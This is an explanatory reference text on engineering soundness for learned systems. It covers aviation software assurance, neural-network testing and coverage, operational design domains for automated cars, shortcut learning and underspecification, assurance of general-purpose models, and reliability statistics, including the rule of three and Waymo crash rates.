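# Engineering soundness for learned systems: assuring AI for human, societal and environmental well-being

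## What does it mean for a learned system to be sound?

Engineers call a bridge or a flight computer sound when they have good reason to believe that it will do its job, without unacceptable harm, wherever its makers intend people to use it. That standard is harder to meet for learned systems, in which at least one part, typically a neural network, got its behaviour by training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Medical imaging, driver assistance and drones already use such parts. The established ways of showing that a computer system is sound were developed for software that people wrote line by line, and they have a very good record in aviation. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could take one flight a day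 for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Reliable software is part of the reason the risk is so low.

### How engineers assure flight-control software

A simplified example is the software that moves an airliner's flaps, the panels that slide out from the wing to give extra lift at low speed. If the flaps extend when the aircraft is flying too fast, the air can tear them. Having the flaps out at high speed is therefore a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm. *Risk* combines how bad the harm would be with how often it would happen; *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) multiplies the two. To address the hazard, engineers write a *requirement* that the flaps must not extend above a stated airspeed. The requirement describes an effect in the world but not how to achieve it. Engineers put that in a *specification*, a statement of what the system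 must do that is exact enough for anyone to judge a behaviour right or wrong. Here, the specification might be to ignore the command to extend when measured airspeed is above the limit. A programmer turns that into a line or two of code, and a tester runs the code at airspeeds just below, at and just above the limit.

*Verification* means checking that the system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real need. An aircraft's flap software could pass verification and still be dangerous if somebody chose the wrong limit or if the airspeed reading is false. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the ocean.

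Rushby divides validation and verification into four claims: the requirements satisfy the customer's intent, the assumptions correctly describe the world, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the implementation satisfies the specification. Validation covers the first two and verification the last two. *Assurance* means producing justified confidence in claims like these. *Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system, process or organisation meets a stated standard.

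The central document for civil aircraft software is DO-178C, which a joint American and European committee completed in 2011. *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recognises it as guidance made up of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. How much evidence a manufacturer must provide depends on the worst that a fault could do. By Rushby's count, software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A) has to meet 71 objectives, and people independent of the developers must check 33 of them. Software whose failure could have at worst a minor effect (Level D) has to meet 26, with independent checks on 5.

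Much of that evidence is tracing, which runs in both directions at Level A, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes. Every system requirement must trace through two layers of software requirements to source code and test cases, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a finding against the manufacturer even if it works. Testers also measure coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. If the flap code acts only when the lever is down, the airspeed is low and the hydraulic pressure is normal, Level A tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

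Soundness requires that engineers can predict how a system will behave, and they accept extra complexity to get that predictability. The rules for moving an aircraft's control surfaces have to change between a slow take-off in dense air and a fast cruise in thin air. A single adaptive rule could manage the whole range, but Rushby reports that the industry considers such rules too unpredictable and instead uses as many as 30 separately certified rules, with complicated logic to smooth the changeovers.

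In 2017, Rushby knew of no aircraft accident or serious incident that investigators had traced to a flaw in software development, though some had implicated flawed requirements. He also conceded that nobody has a good account of why the guidelines succeed. Part of the answer may lie in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructed for the FAA the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. That argument infers that software is safe because it is correct, which does not follow in general. The inference holds in aviation because a separate safety process is responsible for putting everything that safety needs into the requirements. If that process fails, DO-178C will yield a correct implementation of bad requirements.

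### A working definition

A system is sound when its requirements are the right ones, when it meets them across its intended uses, and when there is good reason to believe both. This definition is the reference's own synthesis, not taken from a standard, and its closest forerunner is Rushby's four claims. The requirements must be right for everyone the system can hurt, including people who never chose to use it, because engineers owe a duty to the public as well as to the customer. The intended uses are the tasks, users and conditions for which the maker offers the system. For vehicles, engineers specify the conditions in an operational design domain.

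Soundness requires justified reason to believe that a system meets the right requirements, even though meeting them is enough to prevent unacceptable harm. Rushby explains why with a case from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two, and it is two, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true only by luck. A manufacturer whose belief in a system's safety is true only by luck has no grounds for selling the system, and a regulator has no grounds for allowing the sale.

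Several neighbouring words mean something narrower, or something else:

- *Accuracy* is the share of test cases on which the output is right, and a system can be highly accurate at the wrong task.
- *Robustness* means that small changes to an input do not swing the output, which a system can achieve while being steadily wrong.
- *Trustworthiness* has two uses, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*: dependability engineers treat it as a synonym for dependability, while AI researchers use it for the means of achieving and assuring safety.
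- *Alignment* concerns whether a system pursues what people intend, and a well-aligned system with a poor camera can still run someone over.
- A proof tool is *sound*, in the logician's sense, if it never reports a false property as proved.
- An argument is *sound* if its steps are valid and its premises true.

### What training takes away

The following sections use a pedestrian detector in an automated car as a running example. The detector is a neural network that draws a box around each person in the car's camera images. In the typical design that the National Academies describe, it would be one of several such vision components. Other software combines their outputs into a picture of the surroundings before the car plans a path.

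To build a network that detects objects in street images, people collect many such images, draw a box around every object and give it a label such as "pedestrian". The network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training begins with weights that give useless answers. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's boxes and labels are from the human ones, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. Developers then test the network on labelled images that they held back from training. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even when it does, zero loss on new images is not guaranteed, because the statistical theorems that bound the error rest on assumptions that real streets violate.

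A trained detector has no complete written requirement. An engineer can write a top-level one, for instance that the car must detect every person within a given distance, but nobody knows how to state, in terms of pixels, what it is for an image to contain a person. The training examples stand in for that statement, and the National Academies treat them as the component's actual specification. This specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible image. Between the examples, safety depends on the network behaving smoothly, so that an image between two known ones gets an answer between theirs. The examples can also specify the wrong thing. Researchers found that a system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background as evidence for bears. An annotator who carelessly leaves a box off a pedestrian also introduces an error into the specification.

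Tracing is difficult for learned systems in general because training produces the weights, and no engineer can point to the requirement that a given weight implements. Zietsman describes this difficulty but also attributes the failure of tracing partly to randomness, because some AI systems give different outputs for the same input. That is a fair description of a chatbot, but a pedestrian detector with fixed weights will give the same boxes for the same image, apart from small rounding effects on parallel hardware.

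Engineers also lose their understanding of the mechanism. Anyone who reads the flap code can work out what it will do at untested airspeeds. Reading a network's weights does not allow such predictions, and the National Academies judge it impossible to inspect the internals of a large network for gaps and errors. A network can behave strangely in those gaps. For example, a change too small for a person to see made AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, label a school bus an ostrich. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this loss of understanding as the main obstacle, because conventional assurance has to show that properties hold in all circumstances and testing covers only some. In mid-2025 they saw progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but still far less than assurance needs. Unlike a trained network, a modern flight-control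 program is divided into parts with defined jobs, so a reviewer can check each part and each link even if no single person understands the whole program.

Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a network is mostly matrix multiplication, and the branches in the underlying code depend largely on the size of the matrices and hardly at all on the image's content. A photograph of an empty road and one of a road full of children are processed by the same lines of code, so a tester could reach full coverage with a handful of photographs and learn almost nothing.

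Researchers have tried to measure coverage of the neurons instead. The earliest version counted a neuron as covered once some test input had activated it, and Odena and Goodfellow report that 25 random images were enough to cover nearly all of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading example of the more demanding measures that followed, Neural Coverage, which scores a set of tests by how widely the neurons' outputs spread. In their example, two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, at +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, so the coverage score can fall as tests are added. The designers of the measure had proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The same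 four tests give 62.5 if the small values come first and 100 if the large ones do. In experiments on real networks, the order alone could lower the score by up to 10.42 percent. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough.

A better formula might fix those defects, but it would not answer the objection in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) that tests exercising everything a network has learned may only share the blind spots of its training data. In the flap software, coverage shows that the tests reached what the programmers wrote, and tracing shows that the programmers wrote what the requirements call for, but neuron coverage has no equivalent of tracing. The same paper cites preliminary experiments in which coverage scores had no significant correlation with a network's performance or its resistance to attack. However,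 Kim and colleagues mention a measure based on the variety of the inputs, not on the neurons, that does track fault detection well. Coverage can also help find bugs. Odena and Goodfellow used their own coverage measure to guide random changes to images, and quickly found inputs that caused numerical errors in a digit reader (built with a deliberate weakness) where the standard data set had exposed none.

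Learned parts can still go through the conventional process when a failure would do less harm. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites demonstrations up to Level C, the middle of the aviation scale, for selected uses such as classifying runway signs.

### The pedestrian detector against the definition

Choosing the right requirements for the detector is difficult. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby list how the car's sensors classified her. Radar registered a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The laser scanner then registered "other", then a vehicle, and alternated between the two before changing to a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, "unknown" at 1.5 and a bicycle again at 1.2. None of the labels was "pedestrian". Because the labels kept changing, the tracking software never determined where she was heading.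 Uber's method of combining sensors was unusually poor, and better ones have replaced it. Even so, a requirement that set only a percentage of correctly labelled images would have omitted the most important function, which was to estimate steadily where a solid object was going, regardless of its label.

An average score cannot show that a system meets its requirements across its intended uses. If one test image in a hundred shows a wheelchair user at night, a detector can miss every one of them and still score 99 percent. Training makes such failures more likely, because an algorithm that minimises total error will give up performance on rare cases to gain it on common ones. The National Academies therefore propose dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and measuring the error rate in each, with stricter targets where a miss would do more harm.

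The detector's makers also need a good reason to believe that it works. Suppose it has learned to rely on the stripes of a crossing, much as the other network relied on snow. If the test images come from the same streets as the training images, it will score well, and its makers will be in Alice's position with the clock. They can look for such shortcuts by altering the backgrounds of test images, and a separate team can collect its own test data based on its own reading of the requirements. Some doubt will remain, because a safe car must also detect objects unlike any in its training data, and the National Academies find that the assumptions behind such detection cannot be checked before the car is on the road.

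## What are the intended uses, and can they be written down?

The makers of the pedestrian detector cannot show that it is sound until they have said where and for whom it is meant to work. The same detector may suit a slow shuttle on a fenced campus but be dangerous on a city bus.

### Writing the conditions down

For automated vehicles, the written list of conditions is the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving system. These can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a common vocabulary and format for writing an ODD.

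According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the makers must show that the car drives safely within these conditions and detects when they no longer hold. The car must then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. If the makers cannot show that the car is safe enough inside the ODD, they may have to narrow it, which makes the evidence easier to get but the product less useful.

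Engineers can also change a system's surroundings to fit the list. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the other trains. Automated railways of this kind have good safety records. City streets have no such barriers, so the list for a car has to be much longer.

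*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes the operational design domain (ODD) of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and was built to run in a simulator. The ODD is a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h, there is no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian appears, who stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h. The developers chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete the safety argument. They still simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians to cover this narrow ODD. Eight human figures each walked across or along the road in 616 combinations of speed, direction and starting position.

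A city car needs more. A short ODD for the pedestrian detector might exclude snow, unlit roads and speeds above 50 km/h, and then allow five values for each of ten conditions:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | residential street, main road, junction, car park, shared space |
| Car's speed | up to 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 km/h |
| Light | high sun, low sun, overcast, dusk, street-lit night |
| Weather | dry, drizzle, heavy rain, mist, wet road after rain |
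| Distance to pedestrian | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 m |
| Pedestrian | adult, small child, wheelchair user, person with a pram, person with a stick |
| Movement | standing, crossing, walking along the road, running, turning back |
| Clothing | dark, light, patterned, high-visibility, hooded |
| Obstruction | none, parked car, bus shelter, tree, another person |
| Background | wall, hedge, shop window, moving traffic, crowd |

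Ten conditions with five possible values each give 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. A simulator that took one minute per combination would need about 18.6 years to run them all once, and an eleventh condition would raise that to about 93 years. Testers can instead cover every pair of values, which takes only a few dozen scenes. But then they may miss a danger that needs three or more conditions at once, such as a child in dark clothes who runs out from behind a parked car.

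The table also has no entry for a person pushing a bicycle, which the Uber test car encountered in Arizona. Running all 9.8 million combinations would not have revealed the omission.

Listing the conditions also doesn't ensure that the car stays within them. BSI uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where the car is deployed, and notes that these may fall outside the ODD. A car that sets out in dry weather can run into snow twenty minutes later. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems will always stay inside their intended domain, so their method has a separate step for keeping them safe outside it.

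### Hazards that nobody has listed

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken component or a bug, and assumes that the intended function is itself safe. But a detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the specification was inadequate or because a fault-free system does not perform well enough. ISO regards these problems as particularly relevant to machine learning.

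*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes the related point that AI systems in general can do harm while meeting their makers' intent. One of Khlaaf's examples is a car that must get into the correct lane before a turn, which it could do by cutting in on somebody. Engineers therefore add a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force a road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

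ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. An adult crossing at noon is known and, for a competent detector, not hazardous. Low sun shining straight into the camera is known and hazardous, so engineers can improve the camera or exclude the condition. Unknown scenarios that are harmless need no action. The problem is the scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous, which a draft from ISO labels Area 3. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a simulation company's guide to the standard, describes the priority as discovering these scenarios.

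Engineers cannot list the unknown unsafe scenarios in Area 3, because a scenario that has been written down is no longer unknown. They also cannot calculate the area's size by subtracting the known scenarios from the total, since nobody has a complete list. They can aim to make a claim about how often a car will meet such scenarios. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, describes the goal as proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. Long road tests, simulations and reports of incidents after sale provide some of the evidence. Estimates based on this evidence hold only for traffic that resembles the traffic in the tests.

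The standard also covers misuse that engineers can reasonably foresee, including misuse by other road users. For example, a driver may stop paying attention when the car steers and brakes by itself, or may believe that a function is on when it is off. ISO excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". This boundary is hard to apply in practice, because a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool a hands-on sensor is acting deliberately, but any engineer can foresee the trick once it is common.

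### When examples stand in for a specification

An operational design domain can include "dusk" and "small child", but the training images still have to specify what those look like. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why better documentation is unlikely to fix this. If engineers could state the correct output for every possible input, they could probably build the function without AI. Without a complete specification, they cannot identify every possible failure.

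Developers can still write requirements for the data. SMIRK's developers required images of pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle. The boxes around the pedestrians could be at most 10 percent larger than necessary. A table linked these data requirements to the requirements on the detector, which partly restores the tracing that aviation engineers rely on. One requirement called for enough examples to ensure fairness with respect to gender, but the simulator's catalogue of figures contained no girls or female road workers. The developers also required the detector to recognise pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", but used only eight figures to represent all pedestrians.

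Some of what people expect of a system never reaches the data. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) argues that these expectations depend on unspoken, personal knowledge that leaves only faint traces in digital records. An experienced driver slows down for a man swaying at the kerb, but an annotator who labels him "pedestrian" doesn't record that he was swaying.

A data set can fail as a specification in several ways. The simplest is *distribution shift*, a difference between the training and testing data and the data the system receives in use. A detector trained on images of summer streets may do badly when everyone is wearing a winter coat, even if its makers collected and labelled every summer image correctly.

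In *shortcut learning*, a network relies on a clue that stops predicting the right answer outside the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a case that Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions that they judged cancerous. The ink was a good clue because it reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information that was not in the photograph. A network that ignored the ink could therefore have scored worse on test photographs from the same source. The shortcut would fail only when the network was used on patients whose skin no doctor had marked yet.

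Newer networks still rely on shortcuts. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) cites recent work that found this reliance to be common across machine-learning benchmarks, with clues such as image texture, backgrounds and rare words. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, layer by layer. Most of the encoding of the false clue happened in the early layers, and most of the loss of the true one happened in the later layers. If that pattern is general, engineers probably can't remove a shortcut by repairing a single layer.

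*Underspecification* is a different problem, in which the right and wrong networks score about equally well on the test. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images they averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer would have treated them as interchangeable.

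The researchers then tested the copies on heavily pixelated versions of the images. Average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent because of distribution shift. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, which indicates underspecification. Copies within two standard deviations of the average would get between about 14.9 and 24.5 percent right. Scores on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger data set, averaged 55.5 percent on the pixelated images, but its copies also varied several times more there than on the ordinary test.

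The same thing happened with a medical system designed for real use. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting weights. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Evidence about one trained pedestrian detector therefore does not necessarily apply to another built the same way. If the makers correct a few labels and retrain, the new detector may match the old one's test score and still behave differently in fog.

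More recently, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to estimate how variation between seeds affects comparisons of medical imaging models. This variation means that researchers need more evidence to claim that one model beats another, because even two copies of the same model can differ by a statistically significant margin.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down the behaviour that matters and designing stress tests for it. Testers can compare error rates between groups, alter details of test images, or change the conditions, for instance by using a new camera. Each of these tests requires somebody to have thought of the group, detail or condition. The written list and the data set must therefore cover gaps in each other, and the tests will also miss anything absent from both, such as the missing bicycle.

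### Models that people can use for almost anything

A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, has no equivalent of an ODD. People use the same model to draft letters, write software and ask about medicines. Khlaaf argues that this makes assessing the model's safety intractable, because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf proposes writing ODDs for these models too, which still requires someone to choose the application.

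Under the EU AI Act, the *intended purpose* of a system is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions given in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Because sales material counts, a company can hardly advertise a chatbot as a medical adviser and then rely on a disclaimer in the manual. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Unlike the definition in ISO 21448, this one has no exception for deliberate acts.

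This approach makes the provider, who knows the product best and profits from it, write down the intended purpose, and inspectors can then check the product against that text. It also prevents the provider from excusing foreseeable misuse by saying that users were not supposed to do it. It works well for a detector or a tool that reads X-rays. But when the provider intends nearly every use, the intended purpose excludes very little, and little counts as foreseeable misuse either, because the Act defines misuse by contrast with the purpose. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

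The alternative is to assure each application rather than the model. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) recommends focusing audits on the specific application, where the jurisdiction is known and institutions can respond to actual harm. It finds support in the AI Act, under which oversight varies with the risk of the specific use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example in which a firm called RobotCorp uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code. The system under assessment consists of the model, the software RobotCorp has built around it and the permissions that let it submit changes.

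Aviation works similarly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Hazards are in the environment, and a model's developer usually does not know that environment in advance. The developers of each application therefore have to describe it, find the hazards and validate the safety requirements.

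In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) illustrate the point with a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Car engineers do sometimes analyse a component without knowing its final use, but one of the three researchers found this difficult when advising on an electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each front wheel and one to the rear axle, or use motors only at the back, and analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one real design.

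Deliberate misuse provides another argument. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about a deadline. The harmful part is on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. The example is somewhat dated, because an AI agent that writes the email and also builds the page has the missing context, but an attacker can still split the job between separate sessions.

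Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that it can make sense to intervene in the model as well as in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. There are good reasons to include the model. If a thousand firms build on one model, a flaw in it can affect all their products at once, and a firm that rents the model generally cannot inspect it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and it would be reckless to delay those tests until somebody builds an application.

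Examining a model is worthwhile, but it does not make the model's applications sound. Soundness depends on having the right requirements for the intended uses, and most of these requirements don't exist for a general-purpose model until someone chooses an application. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the general quality of software to the quality of the metal in an aircraft part, which engineers expect to be good but which is not enough to make the aircraft safe.

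Even a narrow application leaves much unspecified. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters. It can specify that only ward doctors will use the model, that the input will be the patient's record, and that a doctor will read and sign every letter. It can also foresee that some doctors will sign without reading at the end of a night shift. But the record is free text and may contain anything from a mistyped dose to a pasted email, so the hospital has narrowed the task far more than the input. The hospital's evidence about how the model behaves can also go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that AI systems keep changing through retraining and new tools, and that prompts and connected data strongly affect a model's behavior.

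When nobody can list a system's uses, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest carrying out the full hazard analysis on a range of representative applications. They would include everyday applications as well as the worst cases, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a product repeats it on a vast scale. This would help most with assistants that companies sell directly to the public, since no application developer writes a narrower list of uses for them. These assistants are most like level 5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere and whose operational design domain (ODD) ISO treats as unlimited. A company that offers an assistant for everything has the same burden of proof, unless it is willing to narrow the uses it offers the assistant for.

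## How reliable must the system be, and can testing show it?

Once the makers of the pedestrian detector have stated where it is meant to work, they have to decide how often it may fail there, which depends on the consequences of the failure. The detector can draw a box slightly too wide once a minute without hurting anyone, but even one missed child in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h may be too many over the life of the fleet.

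### From harm to a number

Civil aviation has the best-known scale for this. Regulators sort an aircraft's possible failures by their worst credible effect and set a highest average rate for each class:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, discomfort for passengers | 10^-3 (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10^-5 (1 in 100,000) |
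| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 10^-7 (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 (1 in a billion) |

The European guidance on this rule, AMC 25.1309, explains the last number, which is the strictest target in common use in engineering. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They guessed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or one failure per billion hours.

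Engineers apply these rates to hardware. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require a rigorous development process instead. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components.

In Pai's example, a network looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxies, so that the system can warn a distracted pilot. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces how component failures combine into a system failure, allots 4 × 10^-4 per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to 2 × 10^-4 to allow for the number of signs and the length of a typical flight.

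The network has 12 images in which to find a sign. If one detection were enough and misses were independent, it could miss the sign in 49 percent of images and still meet the target, because 0.49^12 is about 0.0002. But fog that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. If the network always missed the sign in either all 12 images or none, it could miss only 0.02 percent of images. Engineers therefore need to know how errors cluster before they can judge whether an error rate for single images is low enough.

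A failure rate also means little unless the mix of conditions is known. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's failure probability as the total probability, in use, of the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 0.1 percent of people by day and 2 percent at night. If 10 percent of its encounters are at night, it misses 0.29 percent overall. In a taxi fleet with 40 percent of its encounters at night, the same detector misses 0.86 percent.

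### The rule of three

Suppose testers present the detector with n pedestrians and it finds them all. If it has a probability p of missing each one, and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the testers rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996.

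For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the detector finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000. One miss would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and two misses to about 6.3/n.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 percent confidence" means a detector worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95 percent probability that the detector meets the bound.

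The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and the system stays the same. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 video frames of one pedestrian last 100 seconds and are closer to one independent test than to 3,000. The result also stops applying under distribution shift, or when the makers retrain the detector.

### A billion hours

To show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running in parallel would take 342 years. Even 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take 82 years, and a software change could require testers to start again.

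Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could get around this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered reliability growth models, which predict future reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures during debugging. They found that these models would also need infeasible amounts of testing to reach such low rates. Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection for cars. Human drivers may have to take over from the software steadily less often per mile, but extrapolating this trend is useful for planning, not as a basis for safety decisions.

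Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft follows the majority. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion, which meets the target. Testers could check each version in 300,000 hours. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from a mistake that two teams share, those two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours, which misses the target by a factor of ten. Ruling this out by testing would require running the combined system for billions of hours. Independence is also a poor assumption. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on 27 separately written versions of a program, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

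Littlewood and Strigini made the argument in Bayesian terms in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, the probabilities assigned to possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the test results. If the assessor begins with almost no information and the system runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is about t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be reasonably confident that it will survive a billion hours, the assessor must either observe about a billion hours without failure or begin with a very strong belief that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, including good development practice, diverse designs and mathematical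 proof, but did not find enough.

The record of aircraft software does not refute this. It suggests that engineers can build software this reliable, but most of the flying hours came after regulators had approved it. Makers of conventional software can also argue, without counting hours, that a program is so simple and so thoroughly checked that it has no dangerous faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anybody can argue this for a neural network, because failures are too easy to find. Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks.

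### Miles without a death

Driving has a more modest target, because human drivers kill people far more often than aircraft software does. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate were as high as the human one.

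One fleet has now driven almost the shorter distance. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car up to June 2026, in five American urban areas. It compares its crashes with those that police recorded for ordinary drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The rates are crashes per million miles:

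| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row represents 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's method gives a count of 3 a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The bottom row is based on about 183 crashes, which gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance.

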